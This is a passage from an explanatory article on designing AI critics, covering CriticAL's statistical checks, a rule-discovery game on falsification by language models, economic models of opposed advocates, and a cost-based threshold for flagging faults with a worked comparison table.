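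In one experiment, the researchers created data in which the radon level in a house depended on uranium and on the floor where it was measured. They added irrelevant columns for county and soil to the data, then gave CriticAL a statistical model that left out the floor. CriticAL generated 20 criticisms and kept five. Four correctly identified the missing floor variable. The fifth correctly said that the model failed to capture the range of radon levels, but didn't identify the cause. A critic without CriticAL's tests gave generic advice, which often led another language model to add every available column.

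When the researchers paired data with the correct statistical model, the rate of false criticism matched the chosen limit. A user can therefore set that rate in advance, which prompting alone can't guarantee. But the method can only check work that can generate data for comparison, which rules out essays and most proofs. It also filters out invented flaws better than nitpicks, because a trivial mismatch can be statistically significant with enough data.

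Later critics combine language models with other kinds of test, such as the computer algebra in Skepthical, the reviewer of scientific papers.

### When looking for refutation helps

Models can also make the opposite mistake of looking only for evidence that they are right. *Failing to Falsify* (Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied this with a game based on a 1960 psychology experiment. The model sees three numbers that obey a hidden rule. It guesses the rule, proposes three more numbers, learns whether they obey the rule, and guesses again, for up to 45 turns.

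Suppose the numbers are 79, 43 and 31, and the model guesses that all three must be prime. If the real rule is that the numbers never increase, testing 89, 67 and 2 gets a "yes", which is consistent with the wrong guess. Testing 80, 44 and 30 also gets a "yes", but this refutes the guess because none of those numbers is prime.

In one prompt, Jhaveri and colleagues told the model to pick a property of its previous test and try the opposite. In another, they told it to work out the hidden rule and its complement at the same time. They report that such prompts raised the average rate of discovering the rule from 42% to 56%.

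Those figures match the results for the six model configurations that reason at length before answering. For the other five, the average rate rose from 19% to 25% with the "opposites" prompt and fell to 13% with the two-rule prompt. All six reasoning configurations still ran more tests that fitted their guess than contradicted it. The prompts therefore partly corrected a one-sided search for confirmation without making the models search only for refutation.

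The game also gives a truthful answer to every test, so testing a mistaken suspicion uses one turn and shows that it is wrong. A critic of a written argument gets no such answer, though it can check some suspicions if it can run code or look up a source. The benefit of trying to refute a guess in the game is therefore good evidence for testing suspicions, but weak evidence for reporting them untested.

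The researchers also trained Qwen3-8B on the tests it had proposed with the "opposites" prompt. The share of problems it solved within five retries on the 2025 AIME, a mathematics competition, rose from 33% to 60%. But the model retried only after being truthfully told that its answer was wrong, so the result doesn't show how it would treat a correct answer.

### Opposed investigators

Economists have a more formal case for one-sided investigators. Dewatripont and Tirole (1999) argue in *Advocates* that a decision-maker may do better to hire two people who each argue for one side than one person who investigates both. Beniers, Dur and Swank (2003) restate the model in *Sequential Advocacy*.

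Suppose a committee can change a policy in either of two opposite directions or leave it alone. Investigating the case for either change requires effort worth K and produces evidence with probability x. The committee makes a change only if it has evidence for that change and none for the other. It can base investigators' rewards on its decision but not on the evidence itself.

With two advocates, each receives a payment w if the committee chooses its side. If both investigate, this happens with probability x(1 − x). A payment of w = K/[x(1 − x)] therefore just covers an advocate's effort cost K, and the two together receive 2K on average.

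A single investigator has a problem, because finding evidence for both sides leaves the policy unchanged, just as finding nothing does. Having found evidence for one side, the investigator would lose the payment by finding evidence for the other. Investigating both sides raises the chance of a change from x to 2x(1 − x), so the extra effort is worthwhile only if

w ≥ K/[x(1 − 2x)].

The average payment is then at least 2K(1 − x)/(1 − 2x). If x is 25%, this is 3K, compared with 2K for two advocates. If x is 50% or more, no payment of this kind is enough to get one person to investigate both sides.

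The argument depends on several conditions:

- Each side has its own investigator.
- Pay depends only on the decision.
- Investigators cannot forge or hide evidence.
- The decision-maker can see the evidence and weigh it properly.

A lone fault-finding critic fails the first condition, and a critic that invents flaws is in effect forging evidence. The condition about pay often fails too, since a developer can reward a critic for accurate findings. Failing the pay condition may matter less, because *Partisan Advocates* also considers pay that depends on the information provided and still finds partisan investigators cheaper than impartial ones.

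Hidden evidence is a more serious problem. In *Adversarial disclosure with cross-examination*, Fluet and Lanzi model two parties who choose what to reveal to a court. They find that letting each party cross-examine the other makes the court's decisions worse unless there are suitable safeguards.

The theory favours more balance when there is only one investigator. *Optimally Biased Expertise* (Ilinov, Matveenko and colleagues, 2022) considers a decision-maker who already leans towards one option and must rely on one expert. *Essays in Strategic Information Provision* (2023) explains that the best choice is an expert who is less biased than the decision-maker, because such an expert is less certain of the answer and gathers more information.

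The closest equivalent of the two-advocate system would pair a critic with a defender and have a third model or a person check the evidence from both. Beniers and colleagues find that having the advocates work in turn can reduce their total pay, because the second one's reward can depend on what the first has found, but it makes the decision slower or the search less thorough. For a critic and defender, working in turn would mean rewarding the defender for refuting a specific objection. *ReviewerToo* (2025) offers loosely related evidence from reviews of scientific papers. Reviewers assigned different personas had different biases, and combining the reviewers predicted conference decisions better than using one alone.

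### Choosing by the harm of each error

How readily a critic should object depends on the harm of a false alarm, A, and the harm of a missed fault, M. If a piece of work is faulty with probability p, flagging it causes an expected harm of (1 − p)A, and passing it causes pM. Flagging is therefore better when

p > A / (A + M).

If a false alarm wastes 20 minutes of a programmer's time and a missed fault wastes three hours, the critic should flag anything with more than a 10% chance of being faulty.

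Adding a checker lowers the probability of a fault at which the finder should report it. Suppose the checker uses almost no resources, and again keeps 95% of true flags and 20% of false ones. A false flag then wastes four minutes on average, and a true one saves 171 minutes. The finder should therefore report anything with more than a 2.3% chance of being faulty, which is a good reason to make it strongly biased toward flagging.

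The rule needs a reliable estimate of p, and critics' stated confidence rarely provides one. A team can instead measure each option's errors and add up the harm. The table does this for the 1,000 pieces of work in the running example, counting one false alarm as one unit of harm.

| Reviewer | Faults missed | False alarms | Total harm if a miss counts as 5 | Total harm if a miss counts as 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
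| Balanced (c = 0) | 6 | 55 | 85 | 355 |
| One-sided, no checker | 2 | 135 | 145 | 235 |
| One-sided, independent checker | 7 | 27 | 62 | 377 |
| One-sided, checker shares half the mistakes | 7 | 81 | 116 | 431 |

When a miss is as bad as five false alarms, the one-sided critic with an independent checker does best, but the balanced reviewer does better if the checker shares half of the critic's mistakes. Without a checker, the one-sided critic does better than the balanced reviewer only when a miss is worse than about 20 false alarms.
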